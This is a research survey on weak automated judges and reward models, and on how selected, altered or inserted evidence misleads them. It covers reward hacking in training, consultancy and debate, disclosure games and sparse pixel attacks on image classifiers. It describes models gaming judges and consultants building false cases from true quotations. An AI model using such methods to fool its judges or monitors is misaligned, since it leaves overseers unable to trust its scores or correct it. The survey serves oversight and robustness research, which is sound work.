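# Sparse Adversarial Evidence and Weak Automated Judges

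## Automated judges and the inputs that mislead them

An automated judge is a model that scores, ranks or approves the output of another model, or any other input that a person would otherwise have to assess. The typical judge at the end of 2026 is a large language model working from written instructions, though some are small classifiers that do one job. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents a language-model judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the samples to assess, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps a few graded examples) and R is the verdict. The verdict is a score or label for one sample, a preference between two, or a ranking of three or more.

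People use automated judges when reading everything themselves would be too slow. MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools that handle millions of messages each month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the 21 automated evaluators that check this output for student safety, tone, teaching value and structure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a harder reading task when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 having AI read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team still had doubts at the end about whether the AI's account of the agents was true.

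Other judges act as filters or fact-checkers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists classifiers that output a probability of harm as one way to catch people misusing a deployed model. The toolkit in *AgentTune* (2026) includes a judge for groundedness, which is whether the documents the model retrieved support its answer.

The highest-stakes use of automated judges is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something assigns each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A few lines of code can assign the reward for a sum with a known result, but nobody can write such code for a summary or health advice, so a judge assigns it instead. A reward model is a judge used this way. In the older method, developers train a network to predict how people would rate an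 answer and use its predictions as the reward. In the newer method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model with a prompt assigns the reward directly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that model-generated and rubric-based rewards already matter in large training runs.

Sometimes one judge does two of these jobs. In *Rubricon* (2026), a small model called Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored a 9-billion-parameter model's answers to health questions during training. It then graded the trained model on 500 new questions, this time using rubrics written by experts. Although the rubrics changed, a quirk of the shared judge could raise both scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a more careful design, with smaller judges during training and a 120-billion-parameter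 grader only at the end.

### Why the judge is often the weaker model

A weak judge has less knowledge, information or compute than the model it judges. This weakness is mostly a consequence of cost and timing rather than a design error.

Every answer a model tries during training needs a verdict, and there may be millions. *AgentTune* advises against calling a large language-model judge inside the training loop, because the delay outweighs the benefit of a better signal, and offers a compact text classifier instead. At the frontier, the larger problem is that a developer has no stronger model to judge its newest one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) regards a previous-generation model supervising the next one as a natural way for development to proceed, and its experiment follows that arrangement. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solves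 about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems on its own. The larger model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, while the judge stays frozen, meaning it is not updated.

A judge can also be weak because it lacks the relevant documents. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran some tasks in which the judge saw a question and two candidate answers but not the article that would show which was right. They consider this handicap artificial, since a future gap between judge and judged will probably also lie in reasoning, creativity and knowledge. Giving the judge the article removes the handicap, but it wouldn't help a judge that cannot follow a proof.

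A weak judge can be useful because checking is often easier than doing. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move in the board game Go is good, but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use this example in *AI safety via debate* to argue that a limited judge might supervise much stronger players.

How far that hope is justified depends on whether the judge actually checks the work. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter, and the model has to find the total. The model in training correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, which had no reference answer,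 gave the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it. Wang describes such a judge as scoring plausibility, not correctness. The judge was nearly five times the size of the model it was judging, so using a larger model as the judge is not much protection against this kind of error.

### Who gains from a wrong verdict

The arithmetic model did not need to intend to mislead the judge. The training algorithm reinforces whatever the judge accepts, so a wrong answer that reads well enough for the judge to accept earns the same reward as a right one, and it may be easier to produce. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the work stays the same or gets worse. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the adversary here may be "a relatively stupid optimization process".

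The same essay distinguishes a model's ability to exploit its judge from its incentive to do so. The incentive is strongest when the judge supplies the training signal and weaker when the judge only inspects the finished model, although developers restore some of it if they use the verdicts to decide which training runs to abandon.

People also have reasons to mislead automated judges. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a malware writer who makes small changes to a file until a detector classifies it as harmless, even though the file still does damage. In this case the judge is not used to train anything, and whoever supplied the input benefits from the error.

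Deliberate attacks on a judge differ from ordinary error. MagicSchool's evaluators faced no attacker, yet only 0.6% of their flags pointed to a real failure before their overhaul. Russell reports 49% afterwards. Engineers can reduce this kind of error, and averages can describe it, but averages are a poor guide to an adversary's chance of success. Suppose a judge is wrong on one input in a thousand. A test of a hundred inputs will probably find no mistakes, but an adversary who needs only one mistake and can try ten thousand inputs can expect to find about ten.

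### Adversarial examples and how to count a small change

The best-studied way of searching for such mistakes comes from image recognition. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits, by computing a score for each class and choosing the class with the highest score. The raw scores are called logits. The softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" become 0.73 and 0.27, and the classifier chooses "cat".

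A language model used as a judge is often a classifier in this sense. Wang asked the judge whether a solution's final answer was correct, subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes", and rescaled the difference into a reward between 0 and 1.

An adversarial example is an input that is close to an ordinary one but makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner call x′ a targeted adversarial example if it is similar to an input x and the classifier assigns it to a particular incorrect class t. In the untargeted version, any wrong class will do. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses nearly the same wording in its official terminology and calls making such inputs against a deployed model an evasion attack.

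"Close" can be measured in different ways, and the choice changes the problem. The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of places where they differ, regardless of the size of each difference. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference.

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning five white pixels black changes each by 1, so the L2 distance between the original and the altered image is √5, or about 2.24. Shifting every pixel by 0.08 gives about the same distance, 0.08 × √784 = 2.24.

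| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pixels from white to black | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.08 | 784 | 2.24 | 0.08 |
| Five pixels by 0.08 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The first two changes have the same total size, but the first puts five specks on an otherwise untouched picture, while the second spreads a faint haze over all of it. L0 also treats the first and third rows as the same, though hardly anyone would notice the third. It is therefore a poor measure of visibility, though a good measure of how many places an adversary had to touch. In a colour image, a pixel counts once, whichever of its three colour values differ. The smallest possible budget is an L0 distance of 1, and Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) showed in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* that changing a single pixel is enough to change the answer on many images.

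Counting differences carries over to text better than the other two measures do, because words have no agreed equivalent of dimming a pixel by 8%. Two documents of equal length can be compared word by word, and files of quotations or stacks of retrieved pages can be compared item by item in the same way. An evidence item is the unit the judge reads, such as a pixel, word, quotation or document, and L0 distance is the number of items that differ.

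### Consultancy and debate

Often a judge never receives the whole input, only what some interested party presents. Researchers study two arrangements of this kind.

In consultancy, one agent claims an answer and presents the evidence for it. For example, a judge must choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story she has not read. A consultant who has read the story argues for one of the answers, chosen by coin toss. The consultant can write anything, but can also reveal short quotations from the story, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are word for word. She can ask questions and receive replies and further quotations until she has heard enough. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, all the highlighted quotations are still genuine, but they are used to build a false case.

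In debate, two opposed agents take turns arguing before a judge. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method, give the example of Alice and Bob advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has no answer left, and the judge picks whoever said the most useful true thing. The judge does not have to survey every destination, because each debater has a reason to find the flaw that defeats the other's case. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper presents as an empirical claim.

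In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories, using human judges and experts, many of them university debaters. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Just over half of the errors in consultancy came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, a problem that should get worse as consultants become more skilled. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy, but this may only mean that GPT-4 was not good at lying or debating.

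A coin toss is a harsh assumption, since a real model might pick the right answer most of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue, with language models as judges. Those judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, which makes their judgments close to useless as a training signal.

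### Can anyone bound the failure?

The consultant with true quotations and the attacker with one pixel both determine the verdict through a tiny part of the input, but they use different methods. An adversary may select true items, alter a few, or add a few to an otherwise intact input. Very short additions already work on language-model judges. Experiments therefore need to test, separately for each kind of adversary, whether a weak judge fails on a few chosen items in the way that classifiers fail on a few changed pixels.

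An attack that succeeds by changing five pixels proves that five are enough, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one may exist. The standard example is Carlini and Wagner's work on defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden classifiers. Distillation had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their three new attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, succeeded against the hardened networks on every image tested. NIST still describes most defences in the field as empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and vulnerable to new techniques.

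A robustness bound would guarantee that, for a given input x and number r, every x′ within L0 distance r of x gets the same verdict as x. Such bounds exist for small image classifiers. The case is harder for a judge that reads evidence selected by a consultant, or one whose verdicts train the model it is judging. It is not obvious what x is when the adversary chose the whole input, or how useful a fixed r is when the adversary gets millions of attempts.

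## Selecting evidence, altering it and adding to it

When an adversary decides what the judge reads, the natural choice for the fixed input x in a robustness bound is the complete evidence, meaning the d items the judge would have read with enough time and access. An attack succeeds if the judge's verdict on what it receives differs from the verdict it would have reached on x. A bound of this kind does not help if the judge would also have reached the wrong verdict on x.

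In selection, the adversary picks k of the d items, and the judge receives only those k, unchanged. In alteration, the adversary replaces up to r of the d items with anything it likes, so the judge receives some x′ within L0 distance r of x. In insertion, the judge receives all d original items unchanged, plus up to m new ones chosen by the adversary.

Selection can change much of the judge's input, though it looks like the mildest of these methods because everything the judge reads is true. If blanks stand in for the missing items, showing k of d items is the same as deleting d − k of them, and each deletion is a change. For example, if a selector shows 4 of an image's 36 cells, the other 32 go blank and the judge's input lies at an L0 distance of 32 from the full image. Su and colleagues often needed a distance of only 1 to fool a classifier. Ginodi (2010) makes the same link between deletion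 and distance in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, pairing feature deletion with the Hamming distance, another name for L0.

What limits the selector is that every one of those 32 changes must have the same harmless-looking value, the blank. If each cell is either black or white, an adversary who can alter up to 32 cells can produce nearly all of the 69 billion possible images. A selector who shows 4 cells has 58,905 options. (Insertion is deletion run backwards, since it fills blanks with items.)

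An ordinary L0 bound is no use at this size. If the judge gives opposite verdicts on two 36-item inputs, x and y, then a third input made from the first half of x and the second half of y is at most 18 changes from each. The verdicts on x and y can't both survive any 18 changes, because the third input would then need both verdicts. By the same reasoning, a judge whose verdict on x survives any 32 changes can tolerate at most 3 around any input with the opposite verdict. Protection against selection therefore has to come either from the adversary being able only to blank items out, or from information the judge has about how the items reached it.

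### A file of ten items

Suppose a file contains ten true items, seven supporting the right verdict and three supporting the wrong one, and the judge returns the verdict supported by most of the items it sees.

A judge with time for only three items could draw them at random. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 35 contain three items that support the right verdict and another 63 contain two, so the judge is right in 98 of 120 draws, or 81.7%. If a hostile selector chooses the items instead, it picks the one set that contains all three opposing items, and the judge is always wrong.

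Showing the judge more items helps immediately when the items are drawn at random, but when the selector chooses them, it doesn't help until the judge can see most of the file.

| Items shown | Right verdict with random items | Right verdict with a hostile selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | never |
| 3 | 81.7% | never |
| 5 | 91.7% | never |
| 7 | 100% | always |

When the selector must show five items, it adds two supporting items to its three opposing ones and still wins 3–2. When it must show seven, it has to add four supporting items and loses 4–3.

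If the judge reads the whole file, seven items support the right verdict and three oppose it. Altering a supporting item so that it opposes the verdict cuts the lead by two, because one side loses an item and the other gains it. Two alterations make the count 5–5, and a third reverses the verdict. Inserting an opposing item or deleting a supporting one cuts the lead by only one, so the adversary needs five insertions or five deletions to reverse the verdict.

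Item for item, then, deletion is a weaker tool than alteration. The selector wins because its budget is so large: showing three items of ten amounts to seven deletions, two more than it needs. (The section on random masking works out how many alterations a certificate can cover on this same file.)

These counts depend on the judge weighing every item equally. If one item carries as much weight as all the others combined, one change to it may be enough. The later section on short additions describes language-model judges that a few inserted words can sway.

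### Naive and selection-aware judges

The majority judge is naive, meaning it treats the items it sees as a random sample of the file. A selection-aware judge also accounts for who chose the items and for what purpose.

The difference can be large. Suppose a file holds ten items, each pointing to "yes" or "no", and a judge assigns equal probability to every split from 0–10 to 10–0. Before reading any items, it puts the chance of a "no" majority at 45%. It then receives three items, all "no".

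If the three "no" items were drawn at random, they are strong evidence. Such a draw is common in files that are mostly "no" and rare in the others, so Bayes' rule raises the chance of a "no" majority to 95%. But if the items were chosen by a selector who would have argued for "no" whatever the file contained, the judge learns only that the file has at least three "no" items. Eight splits remain, all still equally likely, and "no" has the majority in five of them, so the chance is 62.5%.

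The selection-aware judge still uses the evidence, but it moves only from 45% to 62.5%, while the naive judge moves to 95%. To make this correction, it had to know how many items the file held and which side the selector was on. Studies of selected evidence differ mostly in how much of this information the judge has.

### Judges that cannot tell why something is missing

The least informed judge cannot detect that an item has been removed. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) studies classifiers whose input features may be deleted after training. A deleted feature takes the value zero, so a spam filter cannot distinguish a deleted word from one that was never in the email.

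Their classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and a feature with weight w and value x contributes y·w·x to the margin. The classifier is right when the total margin is positive. An adversary who can delete K features does the most damage by removing the K largest contributions. Training replaces the usual penalty, max(0, 1 − margin), with max(0, 1 − margin + s), where s is the sum of those K contributions, and finds the weights that keep this penalty low across the training examples.

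Training of this kind spreads the weight across more items. If a margin of 4 depends on one contribution of 5, deleting that contribution reduces the margin to −1. The ten-item file also has a margin of 4, from seven contributions of +1 and three of −1, but its margin stays positive after any three deletions.

In a synthetic test with twenty features, one of them highly informative, Globerson and Roweis deleted that feature with increasing probability. A standard classifier's error rate rose, while that of their classifier stayed roughly level. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, their classifier also lost less accuracy than the standard one as up to 150 of the 784 pixels were deleted.

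These tests are weaker evidence of robustness against a selector than they look, because they deleted features at random. The worst-case adversary appeared only in training and in some illustrations, where 50 well-chosen deletions made a five look much like a three. The deletion budgets were also small, whereas a selector who shows 4 cells of 36 deletes 89% of the input. On one of the spam collections, with 185 terms, the advantage was gone after about 20 deletions, and beyond that neither classifier beat always guessing the more common class.

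In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014) trained classifiers to withstand random deletions instead, because they considered the adversarial case "in practice much rarer". That assumption is reasonable for broken sensors, or for a search engine that drops a feature when computing it takes too long, but it is wrong for a selector with a stake in the verdict. In the ten-item file, a random draw of three items has a 1 in 120 chance of being the most damaging set, while the selector picks that set every time.

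A somewhat better-informed judge can see that evidence is missing but doesn't know why. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of American college admissions, where applicants submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both. A missing score may mean that the applicant never took the test or did badly on it.

In the example, each score is either high or low. The college would ideally accept everyone with a high SAT score, along with those who took only the ACT and scored high, and reject applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. But the applicants it wants to reject can leave out their SAT score and look the same as high scorers who took only the ACT. The college has to accept both groups or neither. With the example's numbers, it makes fewer errors by accepting neither, so it rejects some good applicants who hid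 nothing.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding a feature never improves an applicant's result. They prove that a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers, because once applicants respond strategically, any other classifier produces the same decisions as some truthful one. A simple way to build a truthful classifier is to encode all features as positive numbers and allow only positive weights, so that an extra feature never lowers the score.

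The majority judge fails this test, because a selector arguing for "no" does better by hiding the seven "yes" items. A truthful judge could answer "no" only when it sees six "no" items. A selector with a real majority can meet this requirement, but the hostile selector can't because it has only three. This works only if the judge can read six items. A judge that can read only three, and merely counts them, must either answer "no" to every file that contains three "no" items or never answer "no".

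The method also assumes that the classifier learns from honestly reported examples, in which every gap has an innocent cause. If there were no innocent gaps, the college could reject all incomplete applications. A judge trained on files that a consultant has already filtered lacks such honest examples, and requiring complete files isn't an option if the judge is too weak to read them.

### Judges that know how much is missing

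Economists have mostly studied better-informed judges. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can detect that the salesman is hiding something, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

In the simplest case, a seller has one piece of data, such as a quality grade from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 gains by showing it. Buyers then know that a seller who shows nothing has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 gains by showing it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until buyers can conclude that a seller who shows nothing has a 1.

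It stops working when the buyer can take in only k of the N pieces. Milgrom showed that there is then an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that everything unseen is no better than the worst of those. If a seller shows three customer ratings of 9, 9 and 6, the buyer concludes that all the others are 6 or below. The rule is less informative when each piece of evidence is only a "yes" or a "no". If someone arguing for "no" shows three "no" items out of ten, the buyer learns nothing about the other seven, which is why the selection-aware judge above reached only 62.5%.

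None of this works unless the buyer knows N. Milgrom suggested letting N vary in a way the buyer could not verify, but did not pursue it. The set-up in Farina, Fréchette and colleagues' *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), an experiment with 414 students, shows how much knowing N matters. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. The letter A is on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. A sender who knows the colour draws N balls, putting each one back, and shows up to K of them to a receiver, who estimates the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more when the estimate is higher.

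Suppose the receiver sees a single A. If the sender drew only one ball, the odds are 45 to 10 in favour of red, a probability of 82%. If the sender drew fifty and always shows the best ball, even the yellow urn would have produced at least one A in 99.5% of cases, so the A is almost no evidence for red and the right estimate is about 50%. A judge that doesn't know N can't tell which estimate to use.

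Farina and colleagues told the receivers what N was, and the receivers still corrected too little. Their average estimate after a single A was 0.82 when N was 1, as it should have been if nobody hid a ball, and 0.64 when N was 50. Some of that remaining trust was justified, because not every sender was ruthless. Given how the senders actually behaved, receivers made about two thirds of the correction they should have made for fifty draws. They lowered their estimates by 17 points instead of 26 when senders could show one ball, and by 28 instead of 43 when senders could show three.

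A larger pool of evidence does not always make selection worse. Farina and colleagues measured how informative senders were by the correlation between the urn's colour and an ideal receiver's estimate of it. When senders could show three balls, theory predicted a correlation of 0.69 if they drew three, 0.84 if they drew ten and 0.22 if they drew fifty. The correlation rises at ten because a sender who has ten balls but can't show three good ones (As) reveals the urn's likely colour. It falls at fifty because almost any sender can then find three As, so showing them reveals little about the urn.

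The measured values were 0.73, 0.82 and 0.39. The last is well above the predicted 0.22, partly because 17% of senders in that condition tended not to show their best balls when the urn was yellow, which reduced their earnings. A model trained only to win its judge's approval would have no reason to do this, so 0.22 is probably the better estimate for such a model.

### Two selectors with opposite aims

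If a judge can't correct for one selector, it might do better with two who want opposite verdicts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed this using "feature debates". The world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, and the question is about the value of some function of them. Two debaters who know every feature each give an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

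The judge in this model starts with the correct probability for every possible world and updates on each feature without error, but it naively treats the features as though nobody had chosen them. The debaters never lie, because their opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check the feature.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater wins, since either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1, the debate can fail completely. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its joints are perfect, and each debater has ten turns. The honest debater shows ten perfect joints, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant features, such as the paint. If the judge's prior probability that a joint is perfect is close to 0, its estimated probability that the bridge is safe also stays close to 0, although the correct value is 1.

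In another of their constructions, the judge must decide whether an odd number of eleven switches are on, where each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Knowing any ten switches reveals nothing about the answer. Either debater can withhold one, so the judge ends up giving each answer a probability of one half, which is off by one half in every possible world.

The bridge result depends heavily on the judge being naive. An opponent who knew of a bad joint would have won by showing it, so a selection-aware judge could take ten turns about paint as good evidence that there isn't one. With the switches, there is no obvious conclusion to draw because no single switch favours either side.

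Kovařík and Carey also show how a debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem, which forces the honest debater to use a turn stating the equally unlikely fact that resolves it. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several turns to answer one such point. They suggest checking whether swapping who speaks first makes a large difference to the result. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

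Debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Their strengths, measured as log odds, then add up, each debater presents the strongest items first, and the judge's error depends on the difference in strength between the evidence each side has left out. In the ten-item file, the score is 3–3 after three turns each. The honest side still has four items and the other side has none, so a fourth turn each makes it 4–3. A short debate therefore turns the lone selector's certain win into a draw, but a naive judge still needs to see most of the file to reach the right verdict.

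A judge can do better by deciding in advance which combinations of items will persuade it. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) considered five items, each favouring one side or the other. The side favoured by most items is right, but the judge can hear only two of them. They counted how many of the 32 possible files lead to a mistake under different rules.

| Rule | Mistakes in 32 files |
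|---|---|
| One speaker wins with any two items | 10 |
| One speaker wins with two neighbouring items, the five being arranged in a circle | 5 |
| One speaker wins with two items from {1, 2, 3} or with both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both sides present one item at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One side presents an item and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |

Under the four-mistake rule, a speaker with a true majority always wins, because anyone who holds three of the five items must hold two from the same group. A speaker without a majority wins only by holding one of the four qualifying pairs and no other item.

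In the best debate with a reply, only certain items are acceptable answers to each opening item, so the strength of a reply depends on the item it answers. People seem to reason this way to some extent. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to rebut a report that one television channel was better on Tuesday, using a report that the other channel was better on either Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% chose Wednesday, although the two reports carried equal weight. Skipping Wednesday would have looked like an admission that the first channel was better that day too.

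With these rules, the judge needs to know that there are exactly five items, be able to tell which is which, and follow a rule that both speakers know in advance, but it doesn't need a prior probability for every file. The rule with three mistakes is also hard to state in ordinary language, which Glazer and Rubinstein offer as a reason why nobody seems to use it.

They also mention another form of debate that always leads to the right verdict. One side names three items that it says are in its favour, without proving any of them, and the other side wins if it can show that one of the three is not. The same method works on the ten-item file. The hostile side would have to name six items when only three favour it, so at least three of its claims would be false, and the judge could reach the right verdict by reading one of those items. But this requires somebody who has read the whole file to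 point the judge to that item, which nobody does in consultancy.

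## Classifiers that fail when a few pixels change

Researchers have measured alteration most thoroughly on image classifiers, usually with three public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 784 greyscale pixels each, CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 1,024 pixels each in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, usually resized to 50,176 pixels each.

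### Why a sparse change is hard to find

An attacker allowed to change 20 pixels must choose which ones and what colour to give each. A CIFAR-10 image contains about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels, so nobody can try them all.

Attackers with an L2 or L∞ budget avoid this problem by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's score changes with each input value. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, recompute the gradient and repeat. They can't follow the gradient of the L0 distance in the same way, because L0 ignores the size of a change. Each pixel's count jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change and then stays flat, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. Averaging two solutions doesn't work either, because the average of two images with five altered pixels each will usually have ten.

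The gradient of the classifier's score poorly predicts the effect of changing a pixel in a sparse attack, because the gradient describes tiny changes and a sparse attack typically moves a pixel from one extreme to another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the gradient's predictions with the actual effects of altering one more pixel partway through an attack. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet classifiers.

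### Three ways to search

CornerSearch, the algorithm Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, sets each pixel in turn to eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each either off or at full strength. This produces 8,192 test images from one CIFAR-10 image. The algorithm ranks the changes by how far each one pushes the classifier towards a wrong class, and stops if any of them causes a misclassification. Otherwise it combines changes drawn from the top 100, with the first on the list 199 times as likely to be drawn as the last. It tries 1,000 pairs for each class, then 1,000 sets of three, and so on up to 50 pixels.

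On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6% of the images that the network had classified correctly, with a median of two pixels changed. On MNIST, it succeeded on 97.4%, with a median of seven. Larger images require many more queries, and the ranking stage alone takes about 400,000 for an ImageNet image. This stage can also miss pixels that have little effect when changed individually but a large effect when changed together.

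*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ranking with random search. It gives random extreme colours to, say, 50 random pixels. At each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels, and keeps the swap only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. It swaps many pixels at first and only a few later. It needs only the classifier's scores.

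Two ordinary ImageNet networks were wrong on 98.2% and 95.8% of images when Sparse-RS changed 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, using at most 10,000 queries. The best pixel attack with full access to the networks reached 87.0% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled one of the networks every time, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

A simplified model in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* helps explain why random search does so well. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who can change 20 pixels and needs 10 of those to be helpful. A search that makes random swaps and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. A search that accepts every new candidate and has no useful information about which pixels are helpful succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps.

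*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to use gradients by replacing the count of changed colour values with a smooth formula. A value that changes by δ adds δ²/(δ² + 0.001) to the total, so an unchanged value adds 0, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. The total is close to the true count when the changes are large, but it also has a slope, so σ-zero can use gradient descent to reduce it and the correct class's lead together.

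This process on its own produces many tiny changes, and each adds as much to the L0 distance as a large change would. So after every step, the algorithm resets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold to remove more changes while the classifier is wrong, and lowers it while the classifier is right.

σ-zero needs full access to the network. It also counts colour values instead of pixels, so one recoloured pixel can use up three units of the budget. With 24 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, it succeeded on 77% and 75% of images against two hardened networks. Two others resisted better, at 39% and 56%. Their developers had trained them against L1 changes, which are limited by the sum of their sizes. With 100 colour values, however, σ-zero succeeded on at least 98.5% of images against all four.

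On ImageNet, changing 100 colour values was enough to make an ordinary network fail on 99.7% of images and the most resistant of four networks fail on 78.8%. With 150 values changed, the most resistant network failed on 85.8%.

### The strongest attacks in 2026

Since 2024, the usual test of robustness to L0 changes has been Sparse-AutoAttack, which Zhong and Liu (2024) introduced in *Sparse-PGD*. It runs Sparse-RS and two versions of their own attack, also called Sparse-PGD, and counts an image as a failure for the classifier if any of the three succeeds. Sparse-PGD gives every pixel a priority and alters the pixels with the highest priorities. It uses gradients to adjust both priorities and colours, and draws new random priorities if the chosen set of pixels stays the same for three steps.

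The strongest single attack is now Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Like Sparse-RS, it keeps a swap only if the swap helps, but it uses the gradient to decide which swaps to try. It is more likely to pick pixels that look promising, and it chooses their new colours using the sign of the gradient. After trying a pixel, GRS generally doesn't retry it until some swap succeeds, which stops it from repeatedly trying a few pixels whose value the gradient overestimates.

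In 17 of 18 main tests, GRS was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one percentage point of it. It was significantly stronger in 8, and it used less than half of Sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation. The rule of keeping only improvements matters most. Without it, the attack failed on 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images.

The table gives the percentage of all test images that a classifier still gets right after each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the better of the two versions.

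| Classifier and budget | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 pixels | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes, 20 pixels | 23.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L0 changes, 20 pixels | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ changes, 50 pixels | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

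These figures are upper limits on robustness. For the classifier trained against L0 changes, combining GRS with Sparse-AutoAttack lowers the figure from 58.0% to 56.3%, so GRS alone missed some successful attacks. Showing that no attack can succeed requires a proof, which verifiers such as *FocusBranch* (2026) aim to provide.

### Training against sparse changes

In adversarial training, developers attack the training images and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. Croce and Hein did this for L0 changes, using a gradient attack called PGD₀, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then undoes all but the k most important pixel changes. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of images correctly when CornerSearch could change ten pixels, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary model.

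Models trained this way later proved fragile under stronger attacks. Zhong and Liu tested a model trained with PGD₀ and found that it was right on 61.1% of images when PGD₀ changed 20 pixels, but on only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack. When they trained with Sparse-PGD instead, their best model, sTRADES, scored 61.7% under Sparse-AutoAttack. It is the L0-trained classifier in the table above, where the results come from a smaller set of test images.

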